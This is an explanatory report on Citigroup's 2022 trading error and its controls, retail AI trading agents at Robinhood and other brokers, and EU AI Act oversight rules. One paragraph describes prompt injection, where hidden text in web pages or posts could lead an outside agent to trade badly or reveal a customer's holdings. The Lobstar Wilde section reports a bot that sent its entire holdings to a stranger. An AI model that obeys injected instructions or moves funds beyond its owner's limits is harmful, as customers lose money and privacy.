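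A second, short pop-up then asked for final confirmation. It showed that the 291 orders left after the hard blocks were worth about $196 billion in total. The trader clicked OK. This click is harder to blame on the design, because the total was over 3,000 times what the trader intended and the pop-up showed few other figures. A clearer first pop-up might have prevented the error, but the trader's response to the second makes that far from certain. Similarly, most people in Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts allowed a dangerous command that the software had paused to show them.

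### What stopped most of the orders

The FCA traced what happened to the basket:

| Outcome | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after starting to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Whole basket | 349 | $444 billion |

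The soft blocks stopped none of the basket, the hard blocks stopped 56 per cent of it by value, and later automatic controls stopped most of the rest. The shares sold were about 0.3 per cent of the basket, but that was 24 times what the trader had meant to sell.

The seven rejections were partly luck, since some markets were closed for a holiday. The suspensions were a real safeguard because the software halted any order that broke certain limits, such as one on the rate of orders, until monitoring staff released it. The staff on duty did not deal with these suspensions, so the orders stayed halted. Unlike an alert, a suspension still works when nobody responds to it.

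The hard blocks in place applied to each stock separately, with limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares, and the average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion. As at Knight, most of the orders passed checks that the total would have failed. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the bank had never extended it to London. Another hard block stopped orders larger than 95 per cent of a stock's average daily trading volume, but it did not cover orders sent through the bank's algorithms. The FCA concluded that either block would have cancelled the whole basket if it had applied.

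Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived, but it suspended only eight orders. Staff had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing, and nobody reviewed it until after the error.

### Correct execution of a wrong instruction

The trader had chosen a common type of algorithm called VWAP (volume-weighted average price). It splits each order into small pieces and spreads them over the day according to how much of the stock usually trades at each time. The FCA found that the algorithm performed as the bank expected.

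The algorithm sold slowly, which probably prevented a much larger loss. It ran for just under 14 minutes and sold an average of about $100 million of shares a minute. At that rate, it would still have passed the intended $58 million after about 35 seconds. Within five minutes, a broad index of European shares was just over 4 per cent below its previous close. The regulators say only that this fall coincided with the sales.

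Citigroup had the opposite kind of failure a year earlier. In January 2021, a software change accidentally disabled a check for duplicate orders in the bank's router. That May, the router turned a client's order for one stock into more than a million smaller orders, at about 600 a second. The PRA reports that the exchange spotted the problem first, because the bank's monitoring relied on notifications from the disabled check.

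The two failures need different checks. The running-total check that Knight lacked can catch a malfunctioning router. It would not have caught Citigroup's error in 2022, because the algorithm's orders never exceeded the amount it was instructed to sell. More tests of the algorithm alone wouldn't have helped either. Similarly, if the account manager mistypes a revenue figure in her request and Copilot inserts it, the edit would pass a test of Copilot's accuracy.

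A firm can catch a wrong instruction only by comparing it with something else, such as the desk's usual order size or the purpose of the trade. The trader expected the client's deal to leave the bank with about $1.1 billion of exposure. The trader meant the basket to offset part of that exposure, but it was about 400 times as large. A program with details of both trades could have made this comparison.

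The distinction is imperfect, because the order-management system also went wrong when it used −1 as a price. The PRA also faulted Citigroup for testing each system separately. Citigroup had not tested the whole chain with a bad instruction to see what would happen after a trader wrongly overrode a soft block.

### Who was watching

At 09:07, the trader opened a risk-monitoring screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's deal, and happened to see that the bank had oversold by $800 million, mostly in European shares. The figure was growing quickly. The trader found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30.

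Knight's staff noticed the problem quickly but took most of an hour to stop it. Citigroup took about ten minutes to notice its problem, even though it had two teams whose job was to notice sooner, and then three and a half minutes to stop it.

The team that normally monitored orders from the bank's own traders was short-staffed, with one post vacant for a year. At 08:48 it handed its duties to a desk that usually watched clients' orders, because of planned leave. Eight minutes later, 284 alerts about unusually large orders appeared within six seconds. The alerts could be traced to a single trader, but the covering desk did not pass them on. As share prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions about the drop and, despite the evidence in their own monitoring system, phoned other trading desks and searched the news for a cause.

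A second team watched for signs of disorderly markets. According to the PRA, the team should have received 234 suspension alerts, but its software filtered out 226 of them. The team e-mailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The alerts had much the same flaw as the pop-up, because each covered only one order. One message saying that a trader had just sent $189 billion of orders would have been much easier to act on than 284 separate alerts.

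### The fines and the new limits

In May 2024, the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 per cent discount for settling. Daily Sabah's *UK regulators slap Citi with $79M fine over trading, control failures* puts the total at $78.5 million, well above the loss on the trades. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

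The Stack's *A Citi popup showed a trader 711 alerts* quotes the bank's description of an individual error that was "identified and corrected within minutes". That is accurate, but the trader who made the error was the one who corrected it. The PRA and Citi's own auditors had repeatedly criticised the bank's controls since 2018, so the regulators had good reason to treat the typing mistake as only the immediate cause.

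Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup had:

- added a $4 billion hard block on the total value of a basket
- cut the hard limit on each stock order from $2 billion to $250 million
- extended the daily-volume block to orders that go through its algorithms
- returned the price-movement threshold to 5 per cent.

The limit on the whole basket is the most important of these because 349 orders, each just below the new per-order limit of $250 million, could still add up to $87 billion.

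But a $4 billion limit is far above the intended $58 million trade. If a trader types an extra zero and enters $580 million, the hard block does not stop the basket. The only check on its total is the soft limit at $100 million, so stopping an error of this size still depends on someone taking a warning seriously.

### Designing a warning that people read

Citigroup traders had probably learned to dismiss the pop-up. In November 2020, one closed it and sent the orders on during a $12.5 million trade. The warning was about a real fault, a software update that had wrongly put price limits on the bank's own orders. The trader said people on the desk often got the pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. The loss was small, and the bank fixed the update, but in 2022 the pop-up still let traders dismiss every soft block at once.

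The bank's auditors had also found in August 2020 that nobody in its European share-trading business checked whether traders' overrides were appropriate. With a record of overrides, managers could have seen which warnings traders always dismissed, and then removed the useless ones or questioned the traders.

*The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that a long list of warnings with a single button to dismiss it may have trained traders not to read it, much as people skip the terms and conditions on a website. It recommends borrowing from aviation, where designers arrange cockpits to avoid overloading pilots and study how crews use them.

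The TRADE's *European regulators launch pre-trade algorithmic trading supervisory action* links the EU's 2024 review of trading controls to the crash of 2 May. In the briefing that followed, ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block require active input, such as re-entering the order's details, and that repeated soft blocks alert monitoring staff.

If the software had only asked for the quantity again, a trader who believed the order was correct could have retyped 58 million. It would be better to require the basket's total value in dollars and have the software compare that entry with its own figure. An entry of 58 million against a computed $444 billion would expose the mistake. If the software cannot compute the total, it should refuse the order until it can.

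### The case for warnings that traders can override

The main argument for soft blocks is that a limit low enough to catch most mistakes will also stop unusual but legitimate trades. For example, in an earlier Citigroup incident in May 2018, a client wanted to move 3.5 million shares in one company from another bank to Citigroup. Citigroup planned to buy and sell the same number of shares at the day's closing price, so the two orders would cancel out.

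The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase and split it into two smaller orders, but only the first reached the closing auction in time. With no matching sale, that order pushed the price up, and when the price fell back the next morning, the bank lost $2.7 million. The monitoring software did not show that the original orders were related, and better handling would have avoided the loss. Still, the trouble began when a hard limit stopped a genuine trade.

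The client's position was 1.5 times the stock's average daily volume. The 95 per cent block that Citigroup extended in 2022 would presumably stop such an order too, even though the trader had made no mistake about its size.

People also tend to loosen limits that get in the way of normal business. The change from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020 may have been reasonable while prices were swinging, but leaving it in place for two years was a mistake. An expiry date would have forced someone to reconsider it.

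ESMA wants any change to a hard block to involve the firm's risk and compliance staff. This protects against a trader who is sure of a wrong number. But reviewing the limit takes time, and an order that has to trade at the closing price may miss the close.

The Citigroup case is good evidence that a firm shouldn't rely on soft blocks to stop an error large enough to move a market. No client's trade required a $444 billion basket, so a hard block on that amount would not have stopped any legitimate business. The case doesn't show how useful soft blocks are overall, because a warning that makes a trader correct an order leaves no incident for regulators to investigate.

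## AI agents that trade in retail brokerage accounts

Since spring 2026, several American brokers have let ordinary customers use AI agents to trade for them. Citigroup had hard blocks and two monitoring teams to keep a trader's mistake from reaching the market. A retail customer usually has only her phone and any limits she has set. But she can limit in advance how much money the agent can trade with, which protects her better than trying to watch it.

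### How a chatbot gets access to a broker

A chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT can discuss shares on its own, but it needs a connection to a broker to buy them. This connection gives the model much more agency without making it more capable. Many brokers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications work with outside services. The broker runs a program called an MCP server, which gives the application a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, which the application passes to the server. The server carries out the request and returns the result to the model through the application.

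Robinhood, a broker with about 29 million customers, opened its MCP server on 27 May 2026. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood launches agentic trading, announces credit card for AI agents* that the company aimed this first version at technically skilled customers. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a Claude Code user can connect the agent by typing one command and logging in, after which the same agent that edits their software can also buy shares.

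On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced a simpler product, Robinhood Agents, which runs inside its own app. The customer names an agent, chooses a model and gives instructions in plain English. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the available models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

Robinhood lets an outside AI agent read data from all of a customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances, holdings and past orders. But the agent can trade only in a dedicated "agentic" account, which the customer funds separately. The separate account limits how much the agent can spend but doesn't protect the customer's privacy. Once the data reaches the AI company, that company's terms apply.

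### From an instruction to a trade

Suppose a customer has put $2,000 into her agentic account and types, "Buy $100 of Ford if it's down at least 2 per cent today." With the tools listed in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, the order could go like this:

1. The agent uses one tool to look up her buying power and another to get Ford's share price. If Ford closed at $12.50 yesterday and now trades at $12.20, it is down 2.4 per cent, which meets her condition.
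2. A third tool tells the agent whether it can buy part of a share. It needs to here, because $100 buys about 8.2 shares.
3. The agent can simulate the order with a review tool, which returns any warnings.
4. If trade approval is on, the customer sees the order and accepts or refuses it.
5. The agent uses another tool to place the order, and Robinhood has it executed.
6. Robinhood sends a notification to her phone and adds the trade to her activity feed.

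The warnings in the third step go to the model, so the customer may not see them unless the agent passes them on. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a set of pre-release terms for employees who tested the in-app version, similarly warned that when the agent traded by itself, testers might not see the quotes and disclosures that people normally see when they place a trade.

A standing instruction is riskier than a single order. One of Robinhood's sample prompts tells an agent to buy $100 of a stock every time the price falls by 2 per cent or more in a day. Most people would probably take this to mean one purchase a day. But the employee testers could schedule tasks as often as once a minute, and Robinhood has announced a similar feature for customers, called Loops. If the stock stayed down, an agent that checked every minute and followed the prompt literally would buy at each check and spend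 the whole $2,000 in 20 minutes.

Knight's router failed in much the same way, because it no longer counted what it had already bought. A good language model might well infer what the customer meant, but she would be safer if she added "at most once a day" to her instruction. A limit that the broker enforced would be safer still, since the model could not misinterpret it.

### When the customer has to approve

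Roberts describes approval as something users can opt for. According to Robinhood's own pages, it is on by default for the in-app agents, and customers see the setting during set-up and can change it at any time.

Approval is less certain for outside agents. Finder, a website that compares financial products, reported in November that Robinhood was still rolling out approvals for these agents and that some customers did not have them. Those customers can tell their agents to show them each order first, but this safeguard works only if the model follows the instruction. Robinhood warns that an agent can trade without a customer's confirmation if the customer has told it to act without asking.

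A customer who makes two trades a week can review each one properly, but people who see many approval prompts tend to approve them by habit. Requiring approval also works poorly with the round-the-clock trading that Robinhood advertises. The company suggests that a Loop could run a strategy overnight and look for opportunities. If the agent finds one at 3 a.m. and has to wait until 7 a.m. for approval, the price may have moved. The customers who most want overnight trading therefore have the strongest reason to turn approval off.

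If the agent can trade without the customer's approval, she is on the loop at best. She is notified of a trade only after it has happened, though the notification may help her prevent the next one. If the agent trades once a minute and she checks her phone after 15 minutes, it has made 15 trades. Robinhood says that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

She can disconnect the agent with one tap. But under the testers' terms, disabling the agent did not cancel orders that Robinhood had already received, so she should also check for open orders.

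It is safer to find out how an agent behaves before it can trade. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood* is the guide to an outside project that connects trading agents to Robinhood. It describes a default setting in which a live run does everything except send the orders. A user can compare a few weeks of these unsent orders with what she wanted. The comparison would probably reveal the repeated purchases in the earlier example if the stock fell far enough during the trial.

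### How much a separate account can lose

If the agent only buys shares with money already in the account, the customer cannot lose more than the account holds, even if she never checks on the agent. Someone with $40,000 in savings who moves $2,000 into an agentic account risks 5 per cent of her savings.

The agent can lose up to the current balance, which may be more than the original deposit. If the account grows to $3,000 and the account holder leaves the gains in it, the agent can lose $3,000. If she loses $2,000 and deposits another $2,000 to win it back, she could lose $4,000 in total.

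Borrowing can break the limit. In a margin account, the broker lends the customer money to buy more shares. If she has $B$ of her own money, holds shares worth $\ell$ times that amount, and the price falls by a fraction $d$, then

$$\text{loss} = B \times \ell \times d$$

The loss exceeds $B$ whenever $d$ exceeds $1/\ell$. Suppose the agent borrows $2,000 on top of her own $2,000, so that $\ell = 2$. If the shares fall by 30 per cent, she loses $1,200. If they fall by 60 per cent, she loses $2,400 and owes the broker $400 plus interest. Brokers usually sell a customer's shares before losses get this large, but a price can drop overnight, before anyone can sell.

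The pre-release agreement let testers open their agentic accounts as margin accounts, with a warning that they could lose more than their initial investment. Those terms do not apply to customers, so customers should check which kind of account they have opened.

The agent can also break the limit by selling options. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy shares at a fixed price. If the agent pays $200 for one, the customer can lose only that $200. But suppose the agent collects $200 by selling someone the right to buy 100 shares at $50, and the customer doesn't own the shares. If the price jumps to $90, she has to supply shares worth $9,000 for $5,000. Subtracting the $200 she received, she has lost $3,800, nearly twice what was in her account.

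Robinhood warns on its product page that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. As of November, though, Finder reported that agents could not place multi-leg orders, which combine several options in one trade. It described the permitted trades as "long equities, options and crypto orders". If "long" applies to the options too, agents can buy them but cannot sell them as in the example, so the limit holds. That may soon change, since Robinhood began with shares alone and added options and crypto within months.

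An agent can also lose money steadily without making any trade that looks wrong. Robinhood charges no commission on shares, but a buyer usually pays slightly more than a seller receives at the same moment. Suppose this difference costs the account 0.02 per cent on each trade and the agent trades the whole balance once a minute. The American stock market is open for 390 minutes a day, so the account would keep

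$$0.9998^{390} \approx 0.925$$

of its value, and the customer would lose about $150 of her $2,000 in a day even if prices did not move. A cap on the size of each trade would not slow this much unless it was very low. A cap on the number of trades would, and so would an automatic stop after a loss of, say, $50 in a day.

### Lobstar Wilde's quarter-million-dollar tip

On 22 February 2026, within three days of going live, an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde sent its entire holdings to a stranger on the social network X instead of a small cryptocurrency tip. Finder reports that an OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier, given it $50,000 and instructed it to "make no mistakes". The usual estimate of the loss, about $250,000, comes from the bot's own posts.

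Finder treats the error as a misread instruction but gives no technical evidence for this. A wrong number or unit could have had the same result, as it did at Citigroup. Whatever the cause, "make no mistakes" was useless as a safeguard because it didn't specify an amount the bot could check the transfer against.

Finder argues that the usual precautions for retail customers would not have prevented the loss, partly because it happened before anyone could react. The argument holds for notifications and activity feeds. But a cap of $500 per transfer, enforced by the software that held the money, would have blocked the payment without anyone having to react. Requiring the owner's approval would also have given them a chance to refuse it.

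If the figures are right, the bot also lost about five times what its owner had given it. A customer who relies on a separate account should therefore withdraw any gains she doesn't want to risk. Robinhood's agents could not have made the same mistake, because Robinhood doesn't let them transfer crypto, but they can still make bad crypto trades.

### How other brokers limit their agents

Several competitors launched similar services in the same few months. According to Finder, Public began rolling out its Agents on 31 March, Coinbase introduced Coinbase for Agents on 11 June, and SoFi launched Composer in late June. The services differ mainly in what the customer approves and what limits apply afterwards:

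| Service | What the customer approves | What limits the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, in-app agents | Each trade, unless she turns this off | A separate account and limits she sets |
| Public Agents | Each agent, before it goes live | The agent has to stay within Public's own system |
| SoFi Composer | The trading rules, before they run | The rules themselves, which she can test on past prices |
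| Coinbase for Agents | The limits she sets for the agent | A separate account, permitted assets, and caps on capital and trade size |

Composer leaves the least to a model's judgement during trading. AI can help write a strategy, but the customer reviews the rules and the software then follows them. This resembles approving a plan in Claude Code, but the software has less room to depart from the plan. The customer can also test the rules on past data, which is much harder with a model that might make a different choice each time. A good result is weak evidence of future profit, because anyone who tries enough rules will find one that happened to work in the past.

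Public also asks for approval at the start, but customers know less about what they are approving than they would with fixed rules, because they have to predict what the agent will do. Coinbase relies more on caps, and compares its product to handing over a gift card instead of full access to an account. Its controls are the closest in the table to the pre-set limits that trading firms use. A cap on trade size would catch an extra zero in an order, but a separate account or an approved strategy might not.

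Webull has fewer barriers. Its MCP server connects an agent directly to the customer's main brokerage account, and Finder found no mention of a separate account in the company's disclosures. The agent could therefore lose much more than a deposit set aside for it.

All of these companies make the customer responsible for errors. Public says the customer alone must decide whether a strategy is suitable and check its instructions. SoFi says that departing from a strategy's logic is at the client's own risk. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) covers up to $500,000 per customer if a broker fails and assets go missing, but it does not cover losses from a bad trade at a solvent broker.

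Coinbase Advisor, a separate product, also makes customers responsible for their own trading, even though Coinbase has registered it with the SEC as an investment adviser with a legal duty to act in its clients' interests. It needs the user's approval before it takes any action. The product is some evidence that AI products can fit within the existing rules for financial advice.

### What the early figures show about trading

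By late September, more than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened agentic accounts. Robinhood announced that its tools were being used nearly 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Roberts describes agents as "transacting" that often, but the count includes uses such as looking up a price. Finder later put the totals at about 200,000 accounts and $1.6 billion traded. If agents had made 30 million trades a day for even 60 days, that $1.6 billion would average less than a dollar per trade.

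The $1.6 billion averages about $8,000 per account. This is the amount traded, not deposited, so a customer could reach it by buying and selling the same $1,000 of shares four times.

None of these figures measures profit. In the product's first months, The Information judged that even the firms handling the orders would have trouble telling how well agents were trading. Finder cites an academic review that found language-model traders can invent information and act on manipulated or unverified data.

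Manipulation is a particular concern because agents often read what strangers write. Robinhood suggests asking an agent to study news and social sentiment, and one of the data services it offers tracks social-media posts about thousands of stocks. Someone who wants to push up a share price could post rumours for agents to find. They could also try prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in a web page or message in the hope that a model will obey it. An outside agent that obeyed might make a bad trade or reveal what the customer holds in other accounts.

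### Why many agents might make the same trade

Roberts suggests that agents might confer with one another and move into or out of an asset together. They could also do this without communicating if thousands of customers use the same few models with the same data, because the agents may separately reach the same conclusion. Economists call this problem herding.

Even a modest tendency to agree has a large effect. Suppose $N$ agents each buy or sell $100 of a stock, with either choice equally likely. If the correlation between any two agents' choices is $\rho$, the typical difference between the number of buyers and sellers is

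$$\sqrt{N\,(1 + (N-1)\rho)}$$

With 10,000 independent agents, $\rho$ is zero and the typical difference is 100 trades, or $10,000. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the typical difference is about 3,160 trades, or $316,000. A power cut similarly affects many driverless taxis in a fleet at once.

The correlation of 0.1 is invented, and the real one could be higher or lower. Customers give their agents different instructions, which should make the agents' trades less alike. The total of $1.6 billion is also small so far. Knight's router built up positions more than four times that size in 45 minutes. At present, retail agents probably could not move the price of a large company's shares much, even if they all traded together.

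AI agents in retail accounts might move a small company's shares, though. Another of Robinhood's sample prompts is a request to build a portfolio of "little-known tickers" in the AI supply chain. If 10,000 customers tried it with $200 each and the models chose similar companies, $2 million could flow into a few stocks that seldom trade. Requiring customers to approve their orders would not prevent this, because each customer would see only her own reasonable-looking order.

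### Who is responsible for a bad trade

Robinhood says that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the outside agents that customers connect, and that customers assume all the risk of the agents' orders. According to Roberts, Robinhood does not consider hosting an agent to be financial advice, and it likens an agent's suggestions or actions to something the customer got from the internet or a friend.

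The comparison works fairly well for a request such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock", because the customer has made the decision and brokers have long carried out such orders without judging whether they are wise. It works less well when she asks an agent to look for opportunities overnight, since a friend may recommend a stock but doesn't normally make the final choice, decide how much to buy and place the order from her account.

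The argument is even weaker for the in-app agents. Robinhood called the agent a "first-party experience" in its pre-release agreement, although another company supplies the language model. Robinhood chooses which models to offer, builds the tools and connects them to the account. It can reasonably say that it doesn't write the model's answers, but it has much more influence over this agent than over one a customer brings from elsewhere.

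When Robinhood launched the service for outside agents, it also said that if a trade looks wrong, its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did (Robinhood, 2026). This is a useful safeguard, but it isn't clear how staff would see an instruction that the customer typed into another company's chatbot. It also seems to conflict with Robinhood's claim that it does not monitor or audit these agents, unless the company means only that it does not do so until someone complains.

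On 23 June, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. The letter, by Foster and Sherman (2026) and five colleagues, asked whether using an outside agent reduces a broker's legal obligations. These include Regulation Best Interest, which requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. They also wanted to know:

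- when an AI agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser
- whether the SEC requires safeguards such as limits on funding and order size, approval procedures and records of transactions
- whether it has studied herding, prompt injection and trading on invented information
- whether it needs new powers from Congress.

The members of Congress complained mainly that brokers' disclaimers leave it unclear who is responsible. An AI company may influence a customer's trades while operating largely outside securities law, and the broker, which is subject to that law, says it doesn't supervise the agent. The members did not ask for a ban, and they accepted that AI might help investors make better decisions.

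They asked for answers by 31 July. Two weeks after that deadline, neither the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, nor Finder had found a public reply. In November, Finder still described the rules as unwritten.

Atkins's earlier speeches suggest that he would be reluctant to restrict the technology. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he cited the SEC's flexible treatment of electronic trading in the late 1990s as an example of a thoughtful response to innovation. He made those remarks before the letter, so he was not responding to its questions.

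In its 2026 oversight report, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees American brokers, named agents that act without human validation as a risk that firms have to manage. But FINRA's rules are written to apply to any technology, and they don't specify how far a broker must supervise an agent that belongs to someone else.

In October, the chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts, asked whether trading agents should register and how to identify them. Identification would especially help with herding, because unless agents' orders are marked, regulators would find it hard to tell whether a sudden fall in prices came from thousands of worried people or thousands of copies of one model.

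### The case for access, and the professionals' doubts

Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, argues that agents give ordinary customers tools that only hedge funds, big banks and specialist trading firms used to have. His argument has some merit, because an agent can check whether a customer has too much money in one industry and adjust her holdings regularly, a dull job that many people neglect. It can also explain a risk in plain language before she trades.

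An AI agent gives a trader little advantage over others if everyone has one, and professional firms will still have faster systems and specialist staff. Brokers like Robinhood also benefit from active trading, because trading firms pay them for customers' orders, an arrangement called payment for order flow. More trades generally mean more revenue, so a customer whose agent trades constantly could be good for the broker even if she loses money. The Information noted that agents' orders might earn Robinhood less than people's orders do, or more if the agents' strategies are easy to anticipate.

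Professional traders expect to keep their jobs for some time, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*). They have an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it may be right for their work. A fund selling a very large block of shares may depend on a trader who knows whom to call. A retail customer buying $100 of Ford stock doesn't need such relationships, but still faces the risk of a rogue agent and has to manage it without a compliance department.

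## How European Union law treats the three kinds of system

American regulators have not yet written specific rules for AI agents that trade, but the European Union has a general law, the AI Act, which can apply to office assistants, robots and trading programs. The Act sets duties mostly by a system's purpose and the harm it could do, rather than by its autonomy. It therefore imposes heavier duties for software that only recommends which job applicants to interview than for an agent that buys and sells shares without anyone's approval.

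### Where autonomy comes into the Act

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" (quoted in Cihon and colleagues). The definition doesn't divide autonomy into levels, so an assistant that suggests a paragraph and one that e-mails it to a client both qualify.

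The word "infers" probably excludes more systems than the word "autonomy" does. Knight's order router traded without anyone's approval, but it would probably fall outside the Act because it only followed fixed rules.

The Act bans a few practices, such as using AI to manipulate people in harmful ways. It allows high-risk systems but sets requirements for their risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, accuracy, security and human oversight. Lighter transparency duties apply to systems that talk to people or generate content, and almost no specific duties apply to most other systems. Separate rules cover general-purpose models. Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

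A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a safety component of a product such as a machine or a lift, or be such a product itself, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. Or it may have a use that the Act lists in its Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
- migration
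- justice and elections.

Only the specific uses listed under each area count.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, state that for the listed uses, human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it doesn't change what the system is for. A provider can claim an exemption if the system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and the amount of work left to people can help prove that. But adding an approval step is not enough to qualify, and a system that profiles people cannot be exempted.

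The guidelines are not binding, but this position makes sense, because companies would otherwise add a single approval click just to lower a system's class. ESMA reached a similar view about traders who release hundreds of computer-generated orders at once.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight and applies only to high-risk systems. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or both.

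As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

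The words "safe state" matter for a two-legged robot, which may fall on someone if a stop button simply cuts its power. The power to reverse an output is more useful to a recruiter, who can reorder a list of applicants, than to a trader, who can't undo a completed sale. Another article of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

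None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. According to its preamble, the reason was delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to assess systems.

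Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Products built on language models may soon lose the exemption if regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

### Four systems compared

| System | High-risk? | Does Article 14 apply? | Law that does most of the work |
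|---|---|---|---|
| Word assistant drafting letters | Normally no | No | Data protection law |
| The same assistant ranking job applicants | Yes | From 2 December 2027 | Data protection and equality law until then, the AI Act afterwards |
| Robot arm with a learned safety function | Yes | Not directly | The Machinery Regulation |
| AI agent trading shares | Normally no | No | Financial markets law |

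**Drafting letters.** Suppose the account manager asks an assistant in Word to draft a letter to a client about a late delivery. Annex III doesn't list this use. The provider must still mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, except when the assistant helps with standard editing. That duty began in August 2026, but products already on sale have until 2 December to comply. Her employer must take steps to improve its staff's understanding of AI, although the amended Act requires no particular level of knowledge. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has more effect on her daily work, because it governs what she and the software may do with the client's personal data.

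The Act treats the assistant the same way whether it shows the letter in a side panel, writes it into the file or e-mails it to the client without asking. The high-risk rules would not require her approval before the assistant e-mails the letter.

**Ranking applicants.** Suppose a recruiter gives the same assistant 200 applications and asks for the best five. The European Commission's draft uses almost this example and classifies the system as high-risk, even though recruiters can override the ranking, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. An assistant that only turns a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications into a job description would be exempt. If it chose the qualifications itself, it would be high-risk, because that choice affects who can get the job.

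Dividing the work among several agents doesn't avoid the rules. If one agent summarises the applications, another scores them and a third invites the top scorers to interview, the Commission would assess the three as a single system.

Who has the provider's duties is less obvious when the assistant is a general-purpose product. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider that presents its assistant as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, has in effect intended those uses too. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service doesn't change this if the advertising shows a recruiter making a shortlist. If the provider has clearly excluded recruitment and an employer sets up the assistant to rank applicants anyway, the employer may take on the provider's duties.

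Under this reading, many office assistants could count as high-risk because of how companies market them. That seems harsh on a provider whose customers only write letters, but a narrower reading would let providers profit from the use of their assistants in recruitment while disclaiming that use in the small print.

The ranking is also hard to override. The recruiter can reject any of the five applicants she sees, but she won't discover that the assistant wrongly put a good one in 140th place unless she reads some of the other 195 applications. A provider could help by adding a few randomly chosen applications to every shortlist. Article 14 doesn't mention this method, but it requires that overseers be able to detect unexpected results.

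Until December 2027, applicants have to rely on older laws for protection. EU equality law forbids discrimination in recruitment whether or not the employer uses software. The GDPR restricts significant decisions made entirely by a machine, and where it allows them, it generally gives people a right to human intervention. Unlike the AI Act's classes, this rule depends on autonomy, so it matters whether a recruiter really considers each application.

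**Trading shares.** Annex III includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not trading. A trading agent is also not a safety component, because the European Commission's draft excludes "purely financial loss" from the dangers that count. The agent is therefore normally outside the high-risk class, however fast or independently it trades. If it chats with a customer, the provider must ensure she knows she is dealing with AI.

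Most of the rules for investment firms' trading systems come from MiFID II and its technical standards, which require order limits and a kill switch. Leaving trading to these rules is sensible, since they are far more specific about speed than the AI Act. But their duties on algorithmic trading apply to investment firms, not to a retail customer who connects her own agent to a broker, so she depends heavily on the broker's controls.

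### The robot arm and the Machinery Regulation

A factory might install a camera system that has learned to recognise people and stops a robot arm when someone comes close. The European Commission gives a system like this as an example of a safety component. Under the original AI Act, its provider would have had to comply with all the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, as well as machinery law.

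The 2026 amendment changed this by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's list of product laws. For products in Section B, the Act still determines whether a system is high-risk, but hardly any of its other provisions apply. The Commission must instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the Act's requirements, including human oversight, and apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment is meant to give manufacturers one set of rules without lowering protection, but whether it does depends on how the Commission words the new requirements.

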